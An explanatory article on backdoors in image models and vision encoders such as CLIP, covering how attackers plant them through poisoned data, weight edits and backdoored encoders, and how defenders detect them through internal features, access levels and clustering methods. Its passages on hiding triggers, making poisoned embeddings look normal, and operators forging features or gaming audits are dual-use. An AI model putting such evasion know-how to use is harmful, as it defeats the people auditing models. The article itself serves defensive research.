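# Detecting backdoors in image models through access to internal visual features

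## What a backdoor in an image model is, and what visual features are

A backdoor in an image model is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants and that appears only when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other images. Since owners test their models on ordinary images, a backdoored model passes, and the backdoor can go unnoticed until someone presents the trigger. Many papers call backdoors "trojans".

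An image model computes many intermediate numbers, called its internal features, as it turns an image into an answer. Outside users never see these features, but a defender who can read them might be able to identify images that carry a trigger, or tell that the model has a backdoor. Whether, and how well, this works depends on how attackers plant backdoors and what those features are.

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They took a detector that finds traffic signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They trained it so that a stop sign bearing a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, came out as a speed limit. The backdoored detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, which is not a gap that would alarm a buyer. With the yellow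 square in place, it read 90.3% of stop signs as speed limits. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, photographed it, and got "speed limit" with 95% confidence. (They took the note off afterwards.)

### How an attacker plants one

Gu and colleagues planted their backdoor by poisoning the training data. Training adjusts a network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine how it responds, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. The attacker copies some of the stop sign images, pastes a yellow square onto each sign, changes the labels to "speed limit" and adds the copies to the training set. The attacker doesn't need to change the training procedure, because to fit the altered examples the network has to treat the yellow square as evidence for a speed limit.

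Very few poisoned images can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face recogniser trained on around 600,000 images. They added 57 pictures of faces with the same pair of purple sunglasses pasted on, all labelled as one chosen person. The recogniser then identified other faces with those sunglasses as that person more than 90% of the time.

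An attacker who runs the training, such as a cloud service the owner has hired, can also change settings like the learning rate, or rewrite the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) so that a working backdoor lowers it directly.

An attacker can also edit the weights of a trained model. Gu and colleagues found that some neurons in a backdoored sign detector responded only to the trigger, and they multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20. They wanted the backdoor to survive when a user retrained the later layers of the network on clean Swedish signs. The edit strengthened the backdoor, lowering the retrained network's accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%, which a careful user might notice. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes some later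 attacks that flip only a single bit in the stored weights. Searching the training images doesn't reveal such an attack, because the attacker hasn't changed them.

### Patches, blends and labels

The yellow square is a patch trigger: it replaces the pixels in one small area and leaves the rest alone. A blended trigger touches the whole picture. Chen and colleagues mix a pattern k into an image x, pixel by pixel, as

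αk + (1 − α)x

where the blend ratio α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, an image pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 255 becomes 131. They used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise as patterns, and 115 poisoned images gave a success rate above 80%. The attacker can keep α low in the training images, where a person might look, and raise it in the images given to the finished model, because success climbs with α.

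Some newer attacks compute a different trigger for each image. These attacks usually require control over the training algorithm (*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, 2025), whereas an insider with access to the data can plant a fixed pattern.

The attacker also chooses how to label the poisoned images. In the stop-sign attack the labels are wrong (a "dirty-label" attack), and anyone who looks at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" can see the mistake. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested how easily such images can be found. They trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the 50,000 images in a training set, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the poisoned images, and these were clearly mislabelled.

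A "clean-label" attack avoids this by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, such as yellow squares on correctly labelled speed-limit signs. The simplest version mostly fails because the network can recognise a speed-limit sign without the square, so training does little to make the network rely on it. Even at 25% poisoning, Turner and colleagues found only one target class where the attack succeeded more than half the time. They improved it by slightly distorting each poisoned image before adding the trigger. A person can still recognise the object, but the distortion makes it harder for the network to classify, so the trigger becomes easier to learn. Clean-label attacks still tend to need more poisoned images, according to the 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for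 Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) extends the idea to training sets that mix real and generated pictures, and hides the trigger in the image generator's compressed representation.

### What is not a backdoor

Someone can also make a network with no backdoor misread a stop sign, by computing a sticker whose pattern exploits that network's particular weaknesses. The result is called an adversarial example. Gu and colleagues describe such weaknesses as bugs in a non-malicious model, whereas an attacker puts a backdoor there deliberately. The attacker can also choose the backdoor's trigger. Earlier researchers had fooled face recognisers with glasses, but they had to design a special pair for each wearer. Chen and colleagues used an ordinary pair of sunglasses from a picture on the internet, and it worked for any wearer.

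A spurious correlation is closer to a backdoor and harder to distinguish from one. If most of the stop signs in a training set happened to stand in front of trees, the network might come to treat foliage as evidence for a stop sign, much as the backdoored detector treats a yellow square as evidence for a speed limit. Unlike the yellow square, the foliage was not planned by anyone, and it is common, while an attacker needs a trigger rare enough not to activate the backdoor by accident. Neither difference lies in how the network computes its output. NIST cites a result showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

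Out-of-distribution images come from a different time, place or set of conditions than the training data. An example is a photograph of a stop sign half covered in snow, if all the training photographs were taken in summer. Its features may look unusual even though no attacker was involved, so a defender who flags every image with unusual features will flag this one too.

### One image through two networks

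The sign detector in *BadNets* is a convolutional network. Take a photograph of a stop sign with a Post-it on it. The first layer slides 96 small filters across the picture, each covering 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, and each filter produces a map with high values wherever the picture matches it (an edge at a certain angle, say, or a spot of yellow). The numbers in these maps are the layer's activations. Each later layer does the same kind of thing to the output of the one before:

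aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the activations of layer i, wᵢ and bᵢ are numbers set during training, and φ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and later layers respond to shapes made from them. The fifth convolutional layer outputs 256 maps. The network cuts out the region of these maps where it has located a sign, reduces that region to a 6 × 6 grid in each map (9,216 numbers in all), passes the result through two layers of 4,096 numbers each, and outputs a score for each class.

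The trigger neurons are in that fifth layer, in three groups. They were active only when the sticker was present, and the other neurons behaved the same with or without it. This is about as favourable to a defender as a backdoor gets. But Gu and colleagues found those neurons by comparing average activations with and without the sticker, which a defender who has never seen the sticker cannot do.

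The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image into square patches. An image H pixels high and W wide, with patches P pixels on a side, gives HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a patch token, and adds information about the patch's position. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the paper's three models, each token has 768 numbers. An extra vector, the class token, collects information about the whole image. The 197 tokens then go through 12 layers.

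Tokens exchange information through attention heads, and each ViT-Base layer has 12 of them. Within a head, every token produces a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 64 numbers. The head takes the dot product of one token's query with every token's key, divides the results by √64, and converts them into positive weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the weighted average of all the values. The table of weights is A = softmax(qkᵀ/√64), with 197 rows and 197 columns, and a single image produces 144 tables, one per head. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that even in the lowest layers some heads draw on most of the image, while others draw mainly on nearby patches.

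After the last layer, the class token is rescaled to give the image's embedding, 768 numbers that later parts of a system can use in place of the picture. A trigger such as a 32 × 32 pixel sticker lined up with the grid starts out in 4 of the 196 patch tokens, whereas a blended trigger starts out in all of them. The sticker can affect the embedding only to the extent that attention carries information about it to the class token.

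### CLIP, and why one encoder matters to many systems

A network that stops at the embedding is a vision encoder. The best-known one is part of CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors with the same number of dimensions, so one can compare a picture with a sentence by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

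Training works on batches. Four images with four captions allow 16 pairings, 4 of them real and 12 wrong; the actual batches had 32,768 pairs and thus over a billion pairings. Write sᵢⱼ for the similarity of image i and caption j. The loss for image i is

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

where τ is a scaling number that training also adjusts. The loss is small when the image is much closer to its own caption than to the others. Captions get the same treatment against images. The result is one space in which a photograph of a stop sign lies near the words "a photo of a stop sign", and this gives a classifier for free: write one such sentence per class, and pick whichever lies closest to the image.

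Training an encoder like this is expensive, so many developers build on one that somebody else trained. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) showed how an attacker can put a backdoor in the encoder before developers build on it. The attacker starts with a clean encoder, some unlabelled images and at least one picture of the target class (speed-limit signs, in our example). The attacker then trains the encoder further so that any image with the trigger gets an embedding like that of a speed-limit sign, while every clean image keeps nearly the embedding it had before.

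A developer who builds a classifier on this encoder inherits the backdoor, even with clean data and honest training. In one test, the encoder was trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the classifier built on it identified German traffic signs. The attack worked 99% of the time. Accuracy on clean images usually changed by less than one percentage point. The attack also worked on CLIP's own encoder, and a single encoder can carry backdoors for several tasks. The attacker deliberately makes the triggered image's embedding resemble an ordinary one, which makes the defender's job harder.

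An encoder can also influence models that do not contain it. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that OpenAI's CLIP was used to filter the 2 billion image-caption pairs of LAION-2B, a dataset used to train other encoders. Those encoders therefore depend partly on CLIP, although this is not evidence that a backdoor would spread to them through the filtering.

### How to score a detector

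Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of backdoor detection in *SoK*, their review of 183 defence papers. Sample detection means deciding whether a particular image is poisoned or carries a trigger. Model detection means deciding whether a model contains a backdoor.

Suppose a sample detector examines 1,000 images, 100 of which carry the yellow square. It flags 90 of those 100, so its true positive rate is 90%. It also flags 45 of the 900 clean images, so its false positive rate is 5%. For model detection, the rates are fractions of models instead of images. A method that flags 40 of 50 backdoored models and 5 of 50 clean ones has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%.

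Most detectors produce a suspicion score, so both rates depend on the threshold the defender picks. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random triggered image scores higher than a random clean one. Say two triggered images score 0.9 and 0.5, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The triggered image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

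The attack success rate describes the backdoor, not the detector, and papers define it in slightly different ways. Turner and colleagues count only images that do not already belong to the target class. If a test set has 900 stop and warning signs and 100 speed-limit signs, and the trigger makes the model classify 810 of the 900 as speed-limit signs, the rate is 90%. The formula in Abbasi and colleagues' survey counts all 1,000 images, so the rate would be 91% if the model still classifies the 100 speed-limit signs correctly. The gap grows when there are few classes. With three equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score 33% under the survey's definition.

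## What the defender is able to see

A defender computes a suspicion score from whatever they can observe of the network. When the network is shown a stop sign with a Post-it on it, the defender might see only the output "speed limit", or every number the network computed to produce it. Papers on backdoor detection often describe this access as "black-box" or "white-box", but two defenders described by the same term may not be able to run the same method.

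### Nine things a defender may or may not have

The sizes in this list are for one image passing through the vision transformer ViT-Base.

- Labels: the winning class, such as "speed limit". In a chat system the equivalent is the text of the answer.
- Scores: a number for each class, say 0.95 for "speed limit" and 0.03 for "stop".
- The embedding: 768 numbers.
- Attention weights: 144 tables, one per head, with about 5.6 million numbers in all.
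- All activations: the token vectors after each of the 12 layers already come to about 1.8 million numbers, and every layer computes more along the way.
- Weights and gradients: with the weights, the defender can compute everything above, and can also edit or retrain the model. Gradients show how an output would change if one pixel or one weight changed slightly, so the defender can search for a trigger step by step instead of guessing.
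- The training data: the images and labels, including any poisoned ones, although the defender doesn't know which those are.
- A clean reference set: images the defender trusts to be free of triggers and uses to learn what normal features look like.
- Altered queries: the right to send many modified copies of an image and compare the results.

Anyone with the model's weights can compute its activations, attention weights and embeddings. But the weights don't come with training data, or with images the defender can trust. A service that returns embeddings may limit how many altered copies of an image a customer can send.

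A defender can sometimes make up for seeing less of a model's internals by running it more times. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) masks an image bit by bit and tracks how its embedding changes. It divides the image into 256 patches, masks them one after another in random order, and uses the first three quarters of the sequence, so checking one image takes about 190 runs of the encoder. It needs no clean images and no internal feature except the embedding. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same group a few months later, runs the encoder only once but needs attention weights from every layer, plus 64 to 128 clean images to set its thresholds. A customer of an embedding service could use only the masking method. A company screening millions of uploads on its own machines would probably prefer the attention method.

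Some attackers leave the encoder alone and put the backdoor in the classification head, the last part of the network, which turns the embedding into class scores. Detectors that work on embeddings miss such a backdoor entirely, which Huang and colleagues give as a reason to use attention weights.

Researchers often assume that the defender has a clean reference set. Abad and colleagues call this assumption standard and adopt it under every threat model they describe. They are less comfortable with defences that need clean images from the training set itself, because someone who downloads a model from a public hub is unlikely to have them. They suggest relying on feature maps or on similar images from elsewhere. The images may not even need to be similar, since the attention method used images from unrelated collections, including photographs of food, flowers and pets. By contrast, *Mitigating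 Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes a defender who controls the whole training process but has no extra images.

### What "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" leave out

A defender who has downloaded a CLIP model may have every weight but none of the training images. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, would call this white-box access, which they define by weights, activations, gradients and the ability to retrain. They put training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box", with source code and documentation. Abad and colleagues include training data in white-box access, and they give a defender with weights but no training data as an example of grey-box access.

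Papers also disagree on whether access to class scores is black-box or grey-box. *ArcGen* (2025), which presents a method for detecting backdoored models, treats predicted probabilities for each class as black-box access. Casper and colleagues and the review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) count sampling probabilities, the equivalent for a model that generates text, as grey-box.

Grey-box access need not include any internal features. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) examines how people investigate an AI system after something has gone wrong. Its typical grey-box investigator is a company that deploys someone else's model and has the logs, prompts and configuration, but nothing from inside the model. The paper describes "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" as "coarse procedural shorthand" and notes that real access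 is often fragmented. An investigator may have the logs but not the system prompt, or the weights but not the data.

Some papers use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe the attacker, and others use them to describe the defender. NIST applies them to the attacker: a white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings, while a black-box attacker can at most send queries. *STEP* (2026), which deals with backdoors in audio models, applies them to the defender. Abad and colleagues apply them to both. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a widely used survey, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker knows the training set. So a reader who learns that someone tested a detector "in the white-box setting" can't tell whether the defender had more to look at, which makes detection easier, or the attacker knew more, which makes it harder.

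Three plainer terms avoid some of this confusion, if they always describe the defender's access. Output-only access means that the defender sees only the model's labels, scores or text. Feature access means that the defender also sees some internal features, but not the weights. Full access means that the defender has the weights. None of these terms covers whether the defender has training data, clean images and enough queries, so those need to be stated separately.

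### Who is dishonest, and who is checking

What a defender can see depends largely on which stage of the model's production the attacker takes part in. An attacker who contributes data can alter images and labels, but the trainer controls everything after that. The attacker may not know what kind of network the trainer will use.

A dishonest training platform can secretly change the clean images and instructions that the model's owner sends it. The owner gets the weights back and can inspect or retrain them, but can't see how the platform produced them. A dishonest supplier of a pretrained model, as in the *BadEncoder* attack, controls the data, the training and the weights. The user can still process images before they reach the model, and can modify the model if the supplier provides its files.

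Li and colleagues conclude from this ordering that a trainer worried about bad data can use a defence designed against a dishonest supplier, because the trainer has everything that the supplier's customer has and more. But someone who only downloaded the trained model can't use a method for cleaning the training set. According to Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of published defences work on a model after training, and 33% work during training.

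| Who is dishonest | Who defends | What the defender would see |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor of data | Trainer | Training data, weights and all internal features, but often no images known to be clean |
| Training platform | Owner who hired it | Weights, all internal features and the owner's own clean data, but not the data or loss that the platform really used |
| Supplier of a pretrained model | Downstream user with the model files | Weights and all internal features, but no training data; reference images only from the user's own collection |
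| Supplier of a pretrained model | Customer of an honest service built on that model | Whatever the service returns: labels, text, scores or an embedding |
| Supplier or contributor of data | Outside auditor whom an honest developer admits | Whatever the developer grants, from outputs alone to weights and training data |
| Operator of a service | Customer | Outputs, and any features the operator chooses to send, genuine or not |
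| Operator of a service | Outside auditor | Outputs, and more only if the operator agrees or the law requires it |

Defenders who can see a model's internal features but not its weights are mostly accessing the model through a service. An honest operator has full access and could run a detector itself, but releasing the features would let customers and auditors check the model without having to trust that the operator had done so. If the operator is the attacker, it may forge the features.

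### What an auditor can learn from outputs

An outside auditor often sees only a model's outputs, which Casper and colleagues argue are a poor basis for finding backdoors. The auditor has to guess which inputs to try, and there are too many to test them all. Suppose the auditor knew that the trigger was a square of 4 × 4 pixels, each black or white, somewhere in a 224 × 224 image. There would still be 65,536 patterns in 48,841 positions, or about 3.2 billion possible triggers, before allowing for colours, other sizes or blended patterns. A guess might activate the backdoor, especially if it also responds to rough approximations of its trigger, but a few thousand normal outputs are only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Casper and colleagues write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

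A dishonest operator that knows which images the auditor will send can correct the model's answers on those images and leave the flaw in place.

With the weights, an auditor can use gradients to search for a trigger. The auditor can also alter the activations directly instead of the pixels, which Casper and colleagues call a latent space attack. Some hidden behaviours may be easier to elicit this way because the network's internal representations are more abstract. Both techniques require more than reading features, because the auditor has to compute gradients or change the activations and observe the effect. Casper and colleagues don't settle how useful it is to read features alone. Their definition of grey-box access includes inner activations, but when they list the techniques each level of access allows, their grey-box example is an auditor who sees sampling probabilities.

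Their argument also applies much better to model detection than to sample detection. NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, because the attacker has to plant the trigger and later present it. A defender who checks every incoming image therefore doesn't need to search billions of patterns. The attacker will eventually send an image containing the Post-it, and the defender only has to recognise that something is wrong with that image.

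More access doesn't guarantee detection. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a proof that, under a cryptographic assumption, a backdoor in one type of model can evade every efficient auditor, even one with all the weights and the training data.

An investigator's access affects what they can conclude. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an AI financial adviser that begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model can test whether poisoned training data caused this. The firm that deployed it can check the logs and replay the parts it controls. A regulator with only the outputs has to build a substitute model and reason from that, so its conclusion will be less certain.

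As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading model that had used more than outputs and limited documentation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports deeper access for the US and UK government institutes that test models before release, but finds that access to internals remains highly limited and depends on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access to fit the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An evaluator might get only black-box access for a minor update, and grey-box access plus substantial background information for a model with much greater capabilities. The proposal is about dangerous capabilities, but an auditor looking for backdoors in a proprietary image model would need similar permission.

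### What current systems return

Anyone who downloads an open-weight encoder such as CLIP has full access. They can run it on their own machine and record every activation.

Commercial embedding services return much less. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2*, in general release since April 2026, returns a vector of up to 3,072 numbers for an image. Google's *Multimodal embeddings API* returns 128, 256, 512 or 1,408 numbers, along with an identifier for the deployed model. Customers using Amazon's Nova models choose a vector of 256, 384, 1,024 or 3,072 numbers and state a purpose, such as image retrieval or classification (*Complete embeddings request and response schema*).

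Gemini Embedding 2 accepts instructions about the task, so the same photograph may produce different vectors under different settings. A defender needs to use the same settings for the clean reference set and the images under test. Knowing the model identifier also helps, because the old reference embeddings no longer describe what is normal if the provider replaces the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list silent updates by providers as an obstacle to reproducing earlier results.

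Jina AI's model can produce either a single vector of 2,048 numbers or a set of token-level vectors with 128 numbers each. The instructions for the downloadable version, *jina-embeddings-v4*, show that token-level vectors are available for images. These might help a defender work out which part of a picture is unusual, but they are still final outputs, not attention weights or activations from earlier layers. For its hosted service, Jina AI advertises "fixed-length vectors" and lists rate limits, including one of 100 requests a minute. At that rate, a customer who sent the masking method's 190 copies one at a time would need about two minutes to check one image.

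Classification services usually return labels or confidence scores, which is how NIST describes query access to a cloud model. The most powerful chat models return even less. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* describes users who see only the output, sometimes with its probability. A multimodal chat system may well compute embeddings internally. For example, LLaVA, an open model that connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model, computes them for every picture. But if a company hosted LLaVA and returned only its text, customers would not see those embeddings.

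In practice, a defender who wants attention weights or early activations needs either a model they can download or a special arrangement with the company that runs the model.

### One poisoned checkpoint, several interfaces

Whether a backdoor works also depends on how a developer reuses the model. Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, reproduced five published attacks on CLIP and saved a poisoned checkpoint (a complete set of weights) for each. Their audit, called DIFE, kept the checkpoints fixed and changed only the interface. One interface classified images by comparing them with phrases like "a photo of an airplane", another fed the visual features to a separately trained classifier, and a third matched images and text for search.

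Two of the attacks share the name BadCLIP, one by Liang and colleagues and one by Bai and colleagues.

| Attack | Classification by text prompt | Classifier on visual features | Image–text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.0001 |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 0.9994 | 0.9992 | 0.0001 |
| Contrastive poisoning | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.0001 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 0.0971 | not applicable | 0.0009 |
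| BadCLIP (Bai) | 0.0973 | 1.0000 | 0.0010 |

The two classification columns give the share of cases in which the model predicted the attacker's class. There were ten classes, so chance would produce about 0.10. The retrieval column measures how well the attack promoted its target in the search results. In three checkpoints, the attacker controlled classification almost completely but barely affected retrieval.

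ToxicTextCLIP plants its backdoor through captions, but a classifier that reads only visual features has no text input that could carry a trigger. Xiang and colleagues leave such "not applicable" cases out of their averages instead of counting them as zero, and they don't treat them as evidence of safety.

They also swapped parts between clean and poisoned checkpoints to locate each backdoor. For BadEncoder, the attack success rate was 0.9998 with the poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, but 0.0988 with a clean image encoder and the poisoned checkpoint's text encoder. Liang's BadCLIP and contrastive poisoning gave nearly the same results, so in all three cases the backdoor was in the image encoder. Bai's BadCLIP needed both an image trigger and a specially trained prompt, and removing either lowered the success rate to about 0.10. This is hard to reconcile with its perfect score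 on visual features, unless the classifier test kept the special prompt in place. The test may have done so, since Xiang and colleagues list downstream classification as that attack's own test.

None of the five put a working backdoor in the text encoder, so Xiang and colleagues built one that did. Adding the nonsense word "xbtd" to a query about automobiles made the model treat it as a query about airplanes. The attack captured 99.1% of the airplane images in their test, while the measured effect through visual features alone was 0.0017. In another test, CLIP chose between candidate pictures from a clean image generator, and the poisoned text encoder increased how often it chose the attacker's target by 75 percentage points. A defender could examine every visual feature in this model without finding the backdoor, because the image encoder is effectively clean.

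The audit covered one size of CLIP, and most of the tests used small images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. It also measured attack success, not detection. The same encoder computes the embeddings in all three tests, and BadEncoder nearly always succeeds in two of them, so its score of 0.0001 in retrieval doesn't mean that its triggered images have normal embeddings. A company that tested only its own search engine could therefore wrongly judge the checkpoint safe, while a defender reading embeddings from that search engine might still detect a triggered image.

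### The argument in five premises

The case for detecting backdoors through visual features needs all five of the following to be true.

1. A mark exists. The backdoor changes the model's internal features in some way that ordinary clean images don't. The neurons in *BadNets* that were active only when the yellow square was present are a clear example, but *BadEncoder* deliberately gives triggered images embeddings like those of ordinary pictures.

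2. The defender sees where the mark lies. Embeddings don't help if the backdoor is in the classification head, and visual features don't help if it is in the text encoder.

3. A clean comparison is available. The defender has trusted images, or a substitute such as masked copies of the same picture, and can tell a triggered stop sign from one that is merely covered in snow.

4. The attacker cannot hide the mark. An attacker who knows the detector and controls the training can train the model to evade it, so the mark has to survive that, or removing it has to weaken the backdoor.

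5. The returned features are true and affordable to release. The operator sends the numbers that the model really computed, and can do so without excessive cost or the loss of valuable secrets. Someone who runs the model on their own computer doesn't need this premise.

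## Finding poisoned images in a training set by their features

When an attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning the training set, the poisoned images are still in it, so the trainer can run every image through the network and compare their features. If most of the images are clean, the trainer can also learn from them what normal features look like, and may not need a separate clean reference set.

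Two methods from 2018 introduced the idea of finding poisoned images by their features, both for classifiers with labelled classes. In the training data of a backdoored sign detector, the label "speed limit" covers real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square. The network assigns both the same label but uses different evidence for each, so their features should differ.

### Spectral signatures

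Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction in which the features of a class vary most. The defender trains the network on the suspect data as usual and then, for each class:

1. computes the feature vector R(xᵢ) of every image with that label, using one of the later layers;
2. subtracts the class mean R̄ from each vector;
3. finds the unit vector v along which the centred vectors spread out most (the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one row per image);
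4. gives each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²;
5. removes the images with the highest scores.

The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times that many. With a limit of 250, they remove 375 images, and at least 125 of those are clean if the guess was right. The defender then retrains from scratch on the remaining images.

Their tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. Adding 250 poisoned images to one class was enough to make the network misclassify over 90% of images containing the trigger. When they added airplanes with a single altered pixel to the "bird" class, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Removing the high-scoring images often removed every poisoned image, and after retraining the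 backdoor had almost no effect.

The same calculation on raw pixels did not reveal the poisoned images, because ordinary pictures differ from each other by far more than one pixel. The poisoned images stand out only after training. The network learns to amplify the trigger because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label.

### An example with two features

Suppose a class has 100 images and the network computes two features for each. The 95 clean images are scattered around (0, 0) with a variance of 1 on each axis, and the 5 poisoned ones all lie at (4, 0).

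The class mean is (0.2, 0), since 5 × 4 / 100 = 0.2. The variance is 1.71 on the first axis and 0.95 on the second, so v points along the first axis. Each poisoned image scores (4 − 0.2)² = 14.44, while a clean image scores 1.04 on average. If the clean points follow a bell curve, only about one in 5,000 would score higher than the poisoned images.

If the poisoned images are at (1, 0) instead, the mean becomes (0.05, 0), and the variances are 0.9975 and 0.95. A variance estimated from 95 random points is typically off by about 0.15, so a gap of 0.05 is well within the estimation error, and v could point in almost any direction. Even if v happened to point along the first axis, each poisoned image would score 0.95² ≈ 0.90, which is less than the clean average of 1.00. About a third of the clean images would score higher than the poisoned ones.

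Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, which must be below one half, and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. In the example, the required squared distance is 6/0.05 = 120, or a distance of about 11. The method already works there at a distance of 4 because the points are well behaved, whereas the proof has to cover every possible distribution. But the formula does show that rarer poison has to lie further away, since halving ε doubles the squared distance required.

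The score doesn't identify the cause of the variation, so a few odd but harmless images could also determine v. According to NeurIPS's published reviews of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), one reviewer raised this before publication and, after the authors replied, was still concerned that they had not tested it.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) splits the images in each class into two groups by their activations in the last hidden layer. The method compresses these activations with independent component analysis, then runs k-means with k = 2, which places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Poisoned images ended up in a different group from legitimate ones more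 than 99% of the time.

K-means returns two groups even for a clean class, so the defender still has to work out whether either group is poisoned. One clue is the groups' relative size, since clean classes tended to split roughly in half, whereas a class with 10% poison splits into groups of about 10% and 90%. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as suspect if it scores above roughly 0.10 to 0.15.

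The third test is slower because it requires training a new network without the suspicious group, then using that network to classify the group. Suppose the group contains 100 images labelled "speed limit", and the new network classifies 8 as speed limits and 90 as stop signs. Chen and colleagues would divide 8 by 90, get 0.09, and call the group poisoned because the ratio is below 1. The 90 stop-sign classifications also show which class the attacker took the images from.

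Tests of the method included the Post-it attack. A mosaic of the images in the suspicious "speed limit" group showed stop signs with notes stuck to them, which a person can confirm at a glance.

Filters like these work against many attacks that use a patch and a wrong label, according to Abbasi and colleagues, but they work less well when each image has its own trigger. Subtle triggers are also a problem. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves poisoned and clean features too close together for clustering to separate them well, although Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel backdoors from the same dataset. Some attackers deliberately prevent poisoned features from separating from clean ones. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found no poisoned images for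 most pairs of classes.

### Allowing for ordinary variation

Spectral signatures also fail if clean images vary more in some other direction, which in real features might reflect lighting or camera angle. If the clean points in the example with the poison at (4, 0) had a variance of 25 on the second axis, the whole class would have a variance of 23.75 on that axis and only 1.71 on the first. The vector v would then point along the second axis, and every poisoned image would score exactly 0.

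The defender could whiten the features, which means rescaling them so that all directions have equal variance. If the poisoned images are included when measuring the variance, however, the rescaling cancels out the extra spread they cause. SPECTRE (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses robust estimates of the mean and covariance, which a small minority of points can't shift far. Whitening with those estimates shrinks the variation caused by lighting, so the poisoned images stand out. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) reports that SPECTRE beats the original method against several attacks.

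SCAn, which Tang and colleagues published the same year, compares classes with each other. It treats each feature vector as the centre of its class plus some variation, assumes that this variation has the same covariance in every class, and estimates the covariance using some trusted images. It then tests whether two centres fit a class's feature vectors much better than one. Tang and colleagues focused on source-specific backdoors, such as a yellow square that changes the model's answer for stop signs but not for warning signs. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that these are stealthier than backdoors that work on any class.

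### Chest radiographs, and a class that is half poison

Researchers still usually use the 2018 versions as baselines. In September 2026, Tamang combined them in an open-source tool called aegis-scan and tested it on CIFAR-10 and on a public set of chest radiographs labelled as pneumonia or normal. The radiographs were only 28 × 28 pixels, and the trigger was a bright 3 × 3 square near one corner.

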